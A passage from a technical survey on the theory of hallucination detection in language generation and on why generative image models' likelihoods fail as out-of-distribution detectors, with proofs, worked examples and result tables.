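Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added a generator to the game. The adversary now picks the set $G$ of everything the generator can output, as well as the target $K$ and the order of examples. At each step the learner sees another member of $K$, checks finitely many strings for membership in $G$, and answers whether $G$ is a subset of $K$. The learner succeeds if its answers are correct from some step on.

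Let $G$ be all of $\mathbb{N}$. The generator hallucinates if the target has a hole and is faultless if it doesn't. To defeat any learner, the adversary withholds one number until the learner answers "outside", then releases it and withholds another:

| Stage | Numbers shown | Number withheld | Stage ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, … | 1 | The learner answers "outside", say after 50 |
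| 2 | 1, then 52, 53, 54, … | 51 | The learner answers "outside", say after 90 |
| 3 | 51, then 92, 93, 94, … | 91 | The learner answers "outside" again |

Every stage must end. If stage 2 went on forever, the target would be $\mathbb{N}$ without 51, and a successful learner would eventually answer "outside". But if every stage ends, the adversary eventually shows every number, so the target is $\mathbb{N}$. The generator then never hallucinates, and the learner has given the wrong answer infinitely often. Charikar and Pabbaraju use a similar adversary on the version of this collection that includes the negative integers.

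A learner that could identify $K$ could also answer this question, so identification is impossible here too. Angluin's condition for identification requires every candidate to have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no strictly smaller candidate contains. $\mathbb{N}$ has none, since any finite set of numbers is contained in some candidate whose hole is elsewhere. Without $\mathbb{N}$ in the collection, identification is easy, because the learner can guess that the hole is at the smallest number it has not seen.

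Judging a single number is also easier than judging the whole generator. A detector that rejects every number that has not yet appeared will eventually be right about any particular number and stay right, because a valid number must appear and an invalid one never does. But after a million examples it accepts at most a million numbers and rejects the infinitely many others. It also rejects every correct output of the generating learner, since those outputs have to be new.

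A much better detector for this collection accepts everything except the smallest missing number. It too is eventually right about each number, and at any step it is wrong about at most two, since it may still accept the hole and may wrongly reject the smallest missing number. So the impossibility here concerns one number out of infinitely many, which would hardly matter in practice.

Charikar and Pabbaraju also consider a collection containing the set of all integers and, for each $i$, the set of integers from $-i$ upwards. If the target starts at $-5$, a generator that prints all integers makes infinitely many invalid outputs, because every integer below $-5$ is invalid. An adversary can still prevent the learner from settling on an answer by releasing the next lower integer whenever the learner answers "outside".

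Karbasi and colleagues proved that, for any countable collection of languages, a learner can detect hallucinations in the limit exactly when a learner can identify the target in the limit. Given an identifier, a detector checks whether any of the first $t$ strings belong to $G$ but not to the identifier's current guess. Given a detector, an identifier runs it on each of the first $t$ candidates as if the candidate were a generator, and names the first one that contains all the examples and isn't reported to hallucinate. A candidate that lacks some member of $K$ is ruled out when that member appears. A candidate strictly larger than $K$ stays consistent with the examples forever, but the detector eventually reports that it hallucinates. The detector therefore lets the learner rule out languages that are too large, which valid examples alone can't do.

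This theorem doesn't apply directly to trained language models, since the support of most of them includes every string. Kalai and Vempala observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that such a model must sometimes hallucinate, so the correct answer is always "outside" if $G$ is its whole support. The question is only interesting if the model is trimmed or $G$ contains only strings above some probability. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a learner could detect that the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold, which is closer to what users want to know.

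### What invalid examples add

Karbasi and colleagues proved that hallucination detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary must show every string in the universe, labelled by whether it belongs to $K$. The learner checks whether $G$ contains any string labelled invalid, and answers "inside" until it finds one. If the target is "$\mathbb{N}$ without 7" and $G$ contains 7, the adversary eventually shows 7 labelled invalid, and the learner answers "outside" from then on.

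They take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, where people mark some of a model's answers as bad. But the theorem sets no limit on how many invalid examples the learner needs, and the number can be large. If 7 is a hole and someone labels numbers drawn at random from the first million, it takes about a million draws on average to get 7.

A model's own output may be an easier source of invalid examples. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) starts from a hypothesis that covers the whole language but is so much larger that random samples from it are almost certainly all invalid. The learner can therefore treat them as invalid without having them labeled. It then finds a new hypothesis that still covers the language but excludes the samples, draws from the overlap of the two hypotheses, and repeats. With enough samples in each round, the excess shrinks. This works only while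 the hypothesis is much too broad. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$ with a single hole, samples from $\mathbb{N}$ are nearly all valid, so the method can't find the hole.

### Covering the whole language

A generator can avoid every invalid string by producing only a narrow range of strings, so we may also want *breadth*. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replaced the adversary's ordering with independent random draws from a distribution whose support is $K$. They asked whether a generator's set of possible outputs can converge to exactly the unseen part of $K$.

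Their answer depends on the *membership oracle problem*, which is to decide whether a given generator could ever output a given string. This is support detection for the model's own distribution. They prove that an algorithm can solve it for a class of generators that includes models that predict one token at a time. Generators in this class can achieve full coverage without invalid output only if the collection is identifiable.

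A generator that eventually covers the target language $K$ exactly can be used to identify $K$, given a membership oracle for the strings it can output. At step $t$, the identifier uses the oracle to find which of the first $t$ strings the generator can output, and adds the examples seen so far. It then names the first candidate on the list that agrees with this set on those $t$ strings. Once the generator covers $K$ exactly, $K$ always agrees. Each candidate listed before $K$ differs from it at some string, and is ruled out when $t$ reaches that string. Identification is impossible for most collections, so for those collections no generator can have both perfect coverage and a detector for its own support.

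Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then removed the condition on the oracle. They proved that exact breadth is possible only for identifiable collections, even if we allow generators that no computer could run. This follows from a more general theorem about any property that a generator can't have for two languages at once. For example, unless the collection is identifiable, no learner can guarantee that its generator's hallucination rate, or its *perplexity* (the geometric mean of one over the probability it gives each token), will be strictly lower on the target than on every other candidate.

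Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings makes the task easier. In our collection, a generator that can print every unseen number except the smallest eventually produces only valid outputs and misses at most one number. But if the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the number it misses keeps changing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the generator must eventually stop changing its set of outputs, this weaker coverage is again as hard as identification.

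In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study generators that never stop making errors and measure the long-run share of steps at which the output is invalid. For every rate $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection for which $\beta$ is the lowest rate any learner can achieve. For another collection, errors must go on forever but can become so rare that their long-run share is zero. For a third, an adversary can prevent any learner from ever producing a correct string.

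All of these collections are uncountable, meaning too large to fit on a numbered list. For a countable collection, a generator needs to make only finitely many errors. It can also achieve the best possible breadth, which is half of the target, because in the worst case the adversary's examples use up the other half. All the languages that a grammar or computer program can define fit on one list, so this hierarchy doesn't explain why language models trained on ordinary text keep hallucinating.

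### Generation errors and classification errors

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination with the statistics of finite data. They relate how often a trained model generates errors to how well its own probabilities separate valid strings from invalid ones, rather than asking what a learner can achieve in the limit.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible strings, divided into a non-empty set $V$ of valid ones and a non-empty set $E$ of errors. The training distribution $p$ gives all its probability to $V$. The model is any distribution $\hat p$ over $\mathcal{X}$, and its generative error $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(E)$ is the chance that a sample from it is invalid. To get a classifier, accept a string $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Then test it on a mixture in which half the strings come from $p$ and half are uniformly random members of $E$, and write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$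 for its error rate (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). For every such $p$ and $\hat p$,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where $A$ is the set of strings the classifier accepts. We can estimate $\delta$ by comparing how often training examples and the model's own samples pass the threshold.

The proof splits twice the classifier's error into the share of $E$ that the classifier accepts and the probability under $p$ of the valid strings it rejects. The model assigns each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the total probability of accepted errors is at least their share of $E$. The model also assigns the rejected strings at least their probability under $p$ minus $\delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can fall on valid strings, because there are $|V|$ of them and each rejected one has probability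 at most $1/|E|$. The rest must fall on rejected errors.

When a model has never seen a person's birthday, there are 365 possible answers, one valid and 364 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is wrong for the valid one and right for the errors, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. Since $\delta$ is zero, the lower bound on the generative error is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The actual generative error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

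The general theorem includes prompts. A prompt $c$ comes from some distribution, the model answers it, and $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and invalid answers to it. The classifier accepts an answer if its conditional probability exceeds $1/\min_c |E_c|$, and the random errors in the test are uniform over $E_c$. The bound keeps its form:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

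Kalai and colleagues argue from this that models hallucinate because generation must fail where valid strings can't be separated from invalid ones. We can also rearrange the result to bound the classifier's error, which is at most half the sum of the generative error, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$. For example, if a model errs on 2% of its samples and the other two terms are 1% each, it misclassifies at most 2% of the test mixture. So under these conditions, a model that generates well also recognises valid strings.

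This doesn't contradict the impossibility of hallucination detection, because the conditions differ:

- The theorem needs a finite space in which errors greatly outnumber valid strings. If we cut our collection off at one million, a target with a hole has 999,999 valid numbers and one error. The ratio is then 999,999 and the bound is empty.
- $\delta$ must be small. A model that only repeats its training examples makes no errors and would reject most other valid strings, but its $\delta$ is large. The generator that prints one safe number at each step has the same defect.
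- The classifier may make some mistakes. The learner in Karbasi and colleagues' game must eventually make none about the generator as a whole.
- The theorem compares two error rates of the same model and doesn't promise that any learner can make either of them small. Labels for invalid strings enter only when someone measures the classifier's error.

The classifier also needs the model's exact probabilities. The pseudorandom generators of the previous section have no efficient evaluator, so they don't contradict the theorem either.

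Standard pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every accepted string by a factor $s$ and renormalise. At $s = 1$, the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so a model that can represent that rescaling hasn't finished training. Later reinforcement learning can make $\delta$ larger, and GPT-4's published calibration curves deviate more from perfect calibration after reinforcement learning than before it.

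For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues bound the error by counting. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$ the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Then, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt n} - \delta$$

If 20% of birthday examples appear only once and $\delta$ is zero, a billion examples give a lower bound of about 19% on the error rate. With a million examples, the correction terms lower it to about 8%. There is also an efficient algorithm with $\delta = 0$ whose error is close to $\mathrm{sr}$, so the bound can't be improved much.

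A system that gives up calibration can avoid hallucinating entirely, for example by looking answers up in a fixed database and otherwise outputting "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that trained models don't abstain more often because of how they are evaluated. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

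### How well language models recognise what they produce

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared language and image models with people. The models could outperform people at producing text and images but consistently did worse than people on measures of understanding the same kinds of material. Production and understanding were also less closely correlated in the models than in people.

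Hallucination detection has also proved difficult in later tests. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) asked six language models, with no examples in the prompt, to find hallucinations in real conversations between people and chatbots. It concluded that none of them was good enough to build a reliable detector from. Larger models generally did better, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 did best overall, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

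Models built for detection make a different kind of error. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The project needed to count the hallucinations among 2,989 answers. A general model, gpt-oss-120b, failed the checks set in advance because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, caught almost all of them, but only 36% to 57% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. The project therefore used Lynx as a first filter and a stronger model, GPT-5, to sort the flagged answers.

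Training on labelled examples helps, as the theory suggests. Azaria and Mitchell, cited by Karbasi and colleagues, trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations for sentences labelled true or false, and it clearly beat methods based on the model's probabilities. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) trained a detector on 36 features of how a diffusion language model arrives at its answer, such as how consistent the answer is. While wrongly flagging at most 30% of correct answers, it caught 66%, 69% and 88% of the hallucinations on three sets of factual questions. That is still weak for practical use. If 200 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, a detector that catches 66% of them finds 132 and may wrongly flag 240 correct answers, so only about 35% of its warnings are right.

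These tests are harder than the one in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Their classifier is tested on errors drawn uniformly from all the plausible ones, most of which a good model gives low probability. A hallucination detector is tested on errors that a model generated, which are mostly ones it gave high probability. A model can therefore reject nearly all of the 364 wrong birthdays for a person and still accept the one it would have generated. None of these later tests measured how well the same model generated and recognised answers to the same questions, so they show that detecting hallucinations is hard but not how far a model's recognition falls short of its generation.

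## What happens when a trained image model's density is used as a detector

Images allow a cleaner comparison than chatbot answers because pictures that certainly don't belong to the training set are easy to find. One can look at a model's samples and then score outside images with the same network. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) did this with three kinds of model, and all three gave some outside datasets a higher density than their own training data. Until then, many researchers had expected a density model to be a safe filter in front of a classifier, much as Bishop had proposed in 1994.

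### The 2018 experiments

They mainly studied Glow, a normalizing flow for images. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, keeping it small enough for a single graphics card, and used it to score images from SVHN, which are photographs of house numbers in the same 32-by-32 format. They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and used it to score the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower means more probable.

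| Images scored | Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| New images from the same dataset | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Foreign dataset | 1.833 (MNIST) | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| One flat colour | 0.339 (black) | 0.589 (mid-grey) |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

The house numbers scored 1.075 bits per value better than new CIFAR-10 photographs. Over 3,072 values that is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph of the kind the model trained on. In histograms, the whole distribution of scores was shifted, so outliers don't explain the difference in averages. Images of a single flat colour scored best. Random pixels scored worse than the 8 bits per value of a model that gives every image the same density, so Bishop's rule catches random noise but misses images that are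 simpler than the training data.

This problem was not visible in the samples. The small Glow came close to the full-size original on CIFAR-10 (3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35), and its samples looked good. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, gave a more striking example with RealNVP, a related flow, trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA. They computed a picture's latent vector, randomly resampled the part corresponding to a 10-by-10 square in the middle, and ran the flow forward again. The model filled the square with a face that matched the surroundings to some extent, even when the picture showed house numbers. But when they used the density of such a model as a detector, it was higher for the house number than for the face in about 94% of pairs.

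Their AUROC figures for RealNVP and Glow show how much depends on the pair of datasets and on which of the two the model trained on:

| Trained on | Foreign images | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
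| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

Nalisnick and colleagues had found the same asymmetry. A model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a low density. Foreign images get the higher density when the training data are complicated and the foreign data are simpler. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) traces this to the entropy of the two datasets (see the next section). Treating high density as foreign would raise the 0.060 in the top row to 0.940, but it would also lower the 0.984 below it to 0.016.

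Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

The reversal also occurs in models other than flows. Nalisnick and colleagues saw it in PixelCNN and in a VAE on both pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher density to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher density to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured an AUROC of only 0.126 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) still uses Glow with SVHN as its standard failure case. Diffusion models also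 fail on some datasets, as discussed below.

### Smaller variance, higher density

A flow computes an image's log-density by adding a volume term, which corrects for stretching, to the log-density of the image's latent vector. In the ordinary Glow, SVHN's latent vectors have slightly lower log-density than CIFAR-10's, but the volume term more than makes up the difference. To look for the cause of the reversed ranking, Nalisnick and colleagues built a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, which makes its density easier to analyse. This version also gave SVHN the higher density.

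Let $P$ be the distribution of the training images, $Q$ that of the foreign images, and $p$ the model's density. Near any point $x_0$, a quadratic approximates $\log p$. If $x_0$ is the mean of both datasets, the terms with the slope cancel, and the difference in average log-density is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\right\}$$

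Here $\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal. Where the log-density curves downwards, as it does around a peak, the dataset with less spread gets the higher average. For the constant-volume Glow, the right-hand side becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\sum_{h,w}\left(\sigma^2_{Q,h,w,c}-\sigma^2_{P,h,w,c}\right)$$

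where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian, $c$ runs over the three colour channels, $\alpha_c$ depends only on the network's weights, and the inner sum compares the variances of the two datasets at each of the 1,024 pixel positions. With pixel values between 0 and 1, those variances add up to 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and to 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The difference is then

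$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

which can't be negative, whatever the weights. So SVHN comes out ahead for practically every constant-volume Glow, including an untrained one. Swapping the datasets changes the sign, in line with the asymmetry. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, and a model trained on it does favour the others. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the idea directly by shrinking pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

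The derivation makes strong assumptions, and they themselves call it a crude approximation. It uses a quadratic, which is accurate only near the mean, while most real photographs are far from the mean. It assumes that the two means are equal, but at some positions they differ by nearly 38 grey levels out of 256. Its last step also sets all covariances between different pixels to zero. The result does not cover PixelCNN, VAEs or the ordinary Glow. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, add that a quadratic log-density amounts to treating the whole dataset as a single Gaussian.

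An experiment by Kim and Yoon shows why this last assumption looks like the most serious. They added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with an ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, the AUROC rose from its usual low value to nearly 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such noise is two or three grey levels and adds 0.0001 to the variance of each value. SVHN's variance per value is about 0.011 lower than CIFAR-10's, a gap roughly a hundred times as large. The noisy SVHN images therefore still had much less variance than the CIFAR-10 images, yet they lost their high likelihood. Faint noise barely changes a pixel's variance, but it makes the pixel hard to predict from its neighbours.

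### What the networks learn

The way a flow earns its likelihood explains why predicting neighbours matters so much. RealNVP and Glow consist of *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves one half of the values, $x_{\text{id}}$, as they are, and transforms the other half, $x_{\text{change}}$:

$$y = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\cdot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ from the unchanged half. The log-density includes the sum of the $s$ values, so training pushes them up. But a large $s$ also magnifies $y$, and the latent Gaussian assigns low density to large values. The layer can keep $s$ high and $y$ small only if $-t$ closely predicts $x_{\text{change}}$, so that $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is small.

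For a flow with a single layer, we can calculate how prediction error affects log-density. If the typical error is $r$, the best scale is $e^s = 1/r$, and each transformed value adds $-\ln r$ to the log-density, apart from a constant. Halving the error therefore adds one bit per value. SVHN's log-density is 1.075 bits per value higher than CIFAR-10's, which is about what we would see if the network's errors on house numbers were a little under half its errors on CIFAR-10.

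In many layers the two halves alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every pixel to be predicted has known pixels next to it. Predicting that a pixel resembles its neighbours works for any smooth picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST could also predict the missing pixels of MNIST digits, which it was not trained on. The scale $s$ was largest in flat backgrounds, which are common in images of digits.

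They then replaced the chessboard layers with layers that predict the bottom half of the image from the top half, or the top from the bottom. The first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reconstructed their half almost perfectly, even for digits, although the flow was trained on FashionMNIST, which contains none. The later layers succeed because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer uses it to reconstruct the top half. They call this co-adaptation, and it works on images from other datasets as well as on images like the training data.

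Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much of the likelihood comes from such low-level structure. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, estimated the distribution of these differences with a histogram, and summed the log-probabilities over each image. This score uses no neural network, yet its rank correlation with the likelihoods of a full Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images was above 0.83. For small Glows trained only on 8-by-8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95.

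Another experiment used a Fourier transform to split images into amplitudes, which describe how much fine and coarse variation an image contains, and phases, which largely determine what we see in it. Combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another produces an image that looks like the one that supplied the phases. Its likelihood under Glow correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

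The training set hardly affects how a Glow ranks images by density. Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models, even though SVHN shows house numbers and CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles. When images share low-level statistics and differ only in what they show, density performs close to chance as a detector. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.517 against CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object.

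The information about objects is in the model, but it contributes little to the total. Glow outputs its latent vector in three parts, from fine detail to global structure. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the fine parts from one image with the global part from another, the global part alone decided which class of object appeared. The fine parts supplied most of the log-likelihood. (Later methods subtract the shared low-level contribution or keep only the global part; the section on corrected scores covers them.)

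A purely local model gives a figure for this. Zhang and colleagues scored foreign images with the full PixelCNN and with the neighbourhood-only version from the opening section:

| Images scored (both models trained on CIFAR-10) | Full PixelCNN | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Samples from the local model have plausible texture but no recognisable content. The additional structure that lets the full model draw coherent pictures therefore raises log-likelihood by 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and does not raise it on SVHN. SVHN scores 0.99 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10, a gap more than seven times as large. So a model can learn to draw the objects in its training set and still rank images mainly by how smooth they are.

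Flows have enough capacity to separate image datasets by likelihood. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated them completely. But the separation didn't carry over to other datasets. A flow trained to give low likelihood to CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to give low likelihood to SVHN still gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

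Ordinary training does not explicitly lower the density of foreign images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite list of foreign images, another density exists that agrees with it on every training image and is as high as we like on the foreign ones. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves the rest of the probability to tiny balls around the foreign ones. The resulting density would fit new photographs badly, so a test on held-out data would reveal the problem. An equal mixture of perfect densities for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, like the mixtures in the opening section, would pass that test. It fits CIFAR-10 almost as well as the perfect CIFAR-10 density does, yet it gives house numbers a very high density. Many densities are nearly equivalent in this way, and the one we get depends on the network's *inductive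 bias*, meaning the kinds of solution that its architecture and training favour. Convolutional image models favour solutions that suit all smooth pictures.

### The shape of the latent distribution

Kamoi and Kobayashi partly blame the *prior*, the distribution of the latent vectors. It is usually a single Gaussian, while many datasets form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A continuous invertible map can't split one connected region into two, so some density must remain in the gap between the clusters, where foreign inputs may fall. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a flow with a single Gaussian prior gave the data an average log-density of −3.25, not much higher than the −4.87 it gave foreign points outside the clusters. With a two-peaked prior, the log-density of the foreign points dropped to −40.11.

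They repeated the test on images with a VAE and a Glow trained only on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, assigning each class to its own hump beforehand. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 for the VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, so the digits became far less probable under both models.

That is a large effect, but the mismatch between one hump and two clusters can't be the main reason the digits come out too probable. When they trained on trousers alone, with a single Gaussian prior, there was only one cluster to fit, and the digits were still too probable (1,977 for the VAE and 1,792 for Glow). The method also needs class labels or a clustering step, and they used small subsets because the full datasets would have needed many humps. It probably works at least partly because foreign images land between humps that are far apart.

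### Does a better fit make a better detector?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if a model matched its data perfectly, and the foreign images had no overlap with the data's support, the model would assign those images an average log-density of minus infinity. Trained models give them high densities, so imperfect fit must be part of the problem. One might therefore expect the reversal to fade as models improve.

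PixelCNN shows some sign of this, but the effect is small. Zhang and colleagues trained local models on FashionMNIST and widened the neighbourhood from one pixel in each direction to five. The score on FashionMNIST improved from 3.17 to 2.88 bits per dimension, and the full PixelCNN reached 2.78. MNIST's score stayed between 1.48 and 1.54 throughout. Its lead over FashionMNIST shrank from 1.63 bits to 1.28, which is still far too large for a working detector.

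In other comparisons, a worse fit comes with better detection. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. On FashionMNIST the fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, while the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside RealNVP's coupling layers so that they could no longer copy pixel detail. MNIST's likelihood then fell below FashionMNIST's, which stayed the same. The same change helped on CelebA, but SVHN's likelihood was still slightly higher than CelebA's. So changing the architecture can greatly affect detection even when the fit stays the same or gets worse.

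*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question most directly and reports three tests.

In one experiment, researchers modelled ImageNet images by their features, the numbers that a trained classifier (a ResNet-50) computes before choosing a label. The density model was a Gaussian mixture with one component for each of the 1,000 classes and a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then blended this matrix step by step into the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The likelihood on ImageNet's own images fell, and the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, rose at every step.

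In another experiment, they trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. The flows with the worst likelihood were also poor detectors. AUROC didn't keep pace as likelihood improved, and it fell among the best-fitting flows.

The remaining test used a Diffusion Transformer, a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet to generate 256-by-256 images. The score was the diffusion loss, the training objective that approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score failed badly on Describable Textures, a set of close-ups of surfaces, but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a set of wild plants and animals. The network could often restore noisy textures that it had never trained on (see the later section on diffusion).

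Li and colleagues explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. The familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, the foreign data follow a Gaussian with mean 2, and the model is a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ we can choose. All three have variance 1. Setting $\mu = 0$ fits the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model away from the foreign data, to $\mu = -1$, increases the KL divergence from 0 to half a nat but raises the AUROC to 0.919. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the KL divergence grows without bound and the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921.

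But this example also shows that a worse fit does not reliably improve detection. If the foreign data have mean −2 instead, the model at $\mu = -1$ is halfway between the two sources and its AUROC drops to 0.5, while the perfect model still gets 0.855. A distorted density helps only when the distortion points away from the foreign data, and nobody knows in advance whether it will. The improvement reported for the Gaussian mixtures may not carry over to other data either, since it is for one foreign dataset. The three tests do establish that likelihood on familiar data is a bad guide to choosing a detector.

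These results are less informative about generation itself. The Gaussian mixtures generate features rather than images, and Li and colleagues compared the flows' likelihoods, not their samples. Only the Diffusion Transformer is a strong image generator, and its training loss is not its exact density. It is still the closest to a direct test, and it failed as a detector on one dataset.

Training for longer sometimes helps. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) used a diffusion model to flag unreliable predictions in scientific problems by estimating the joint likelihood of an input and its predicted answer. The typical log-likelihood stayed near zero for the first 150 rounds of training. Of the checkpoints compared, after 100, 200, 250, 300 and 500 rounds, only the last showed a clear relation between low likelihood and large error. This agrees with the results for flows on CelebA, where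 the worst models were also poor detectors. A model has to learn something about the data before its density can be informative, but after that a better fit may or may not help.

### Where density does work

Flows detect images from other datasets much better when they model a pretrained classifier's features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the resulting 1,792 features per image. Switching from pixels to features raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN, and from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

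Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, reached a similar result with a diffusion model, whose likelihood they computed by turning the denoising process into a deterministic flow. When applied to the features of pre-trained encoders, this method performed about as well as the best detectors. They conclude that likelihood itself is sound and that the problem comes from computing it in image space.

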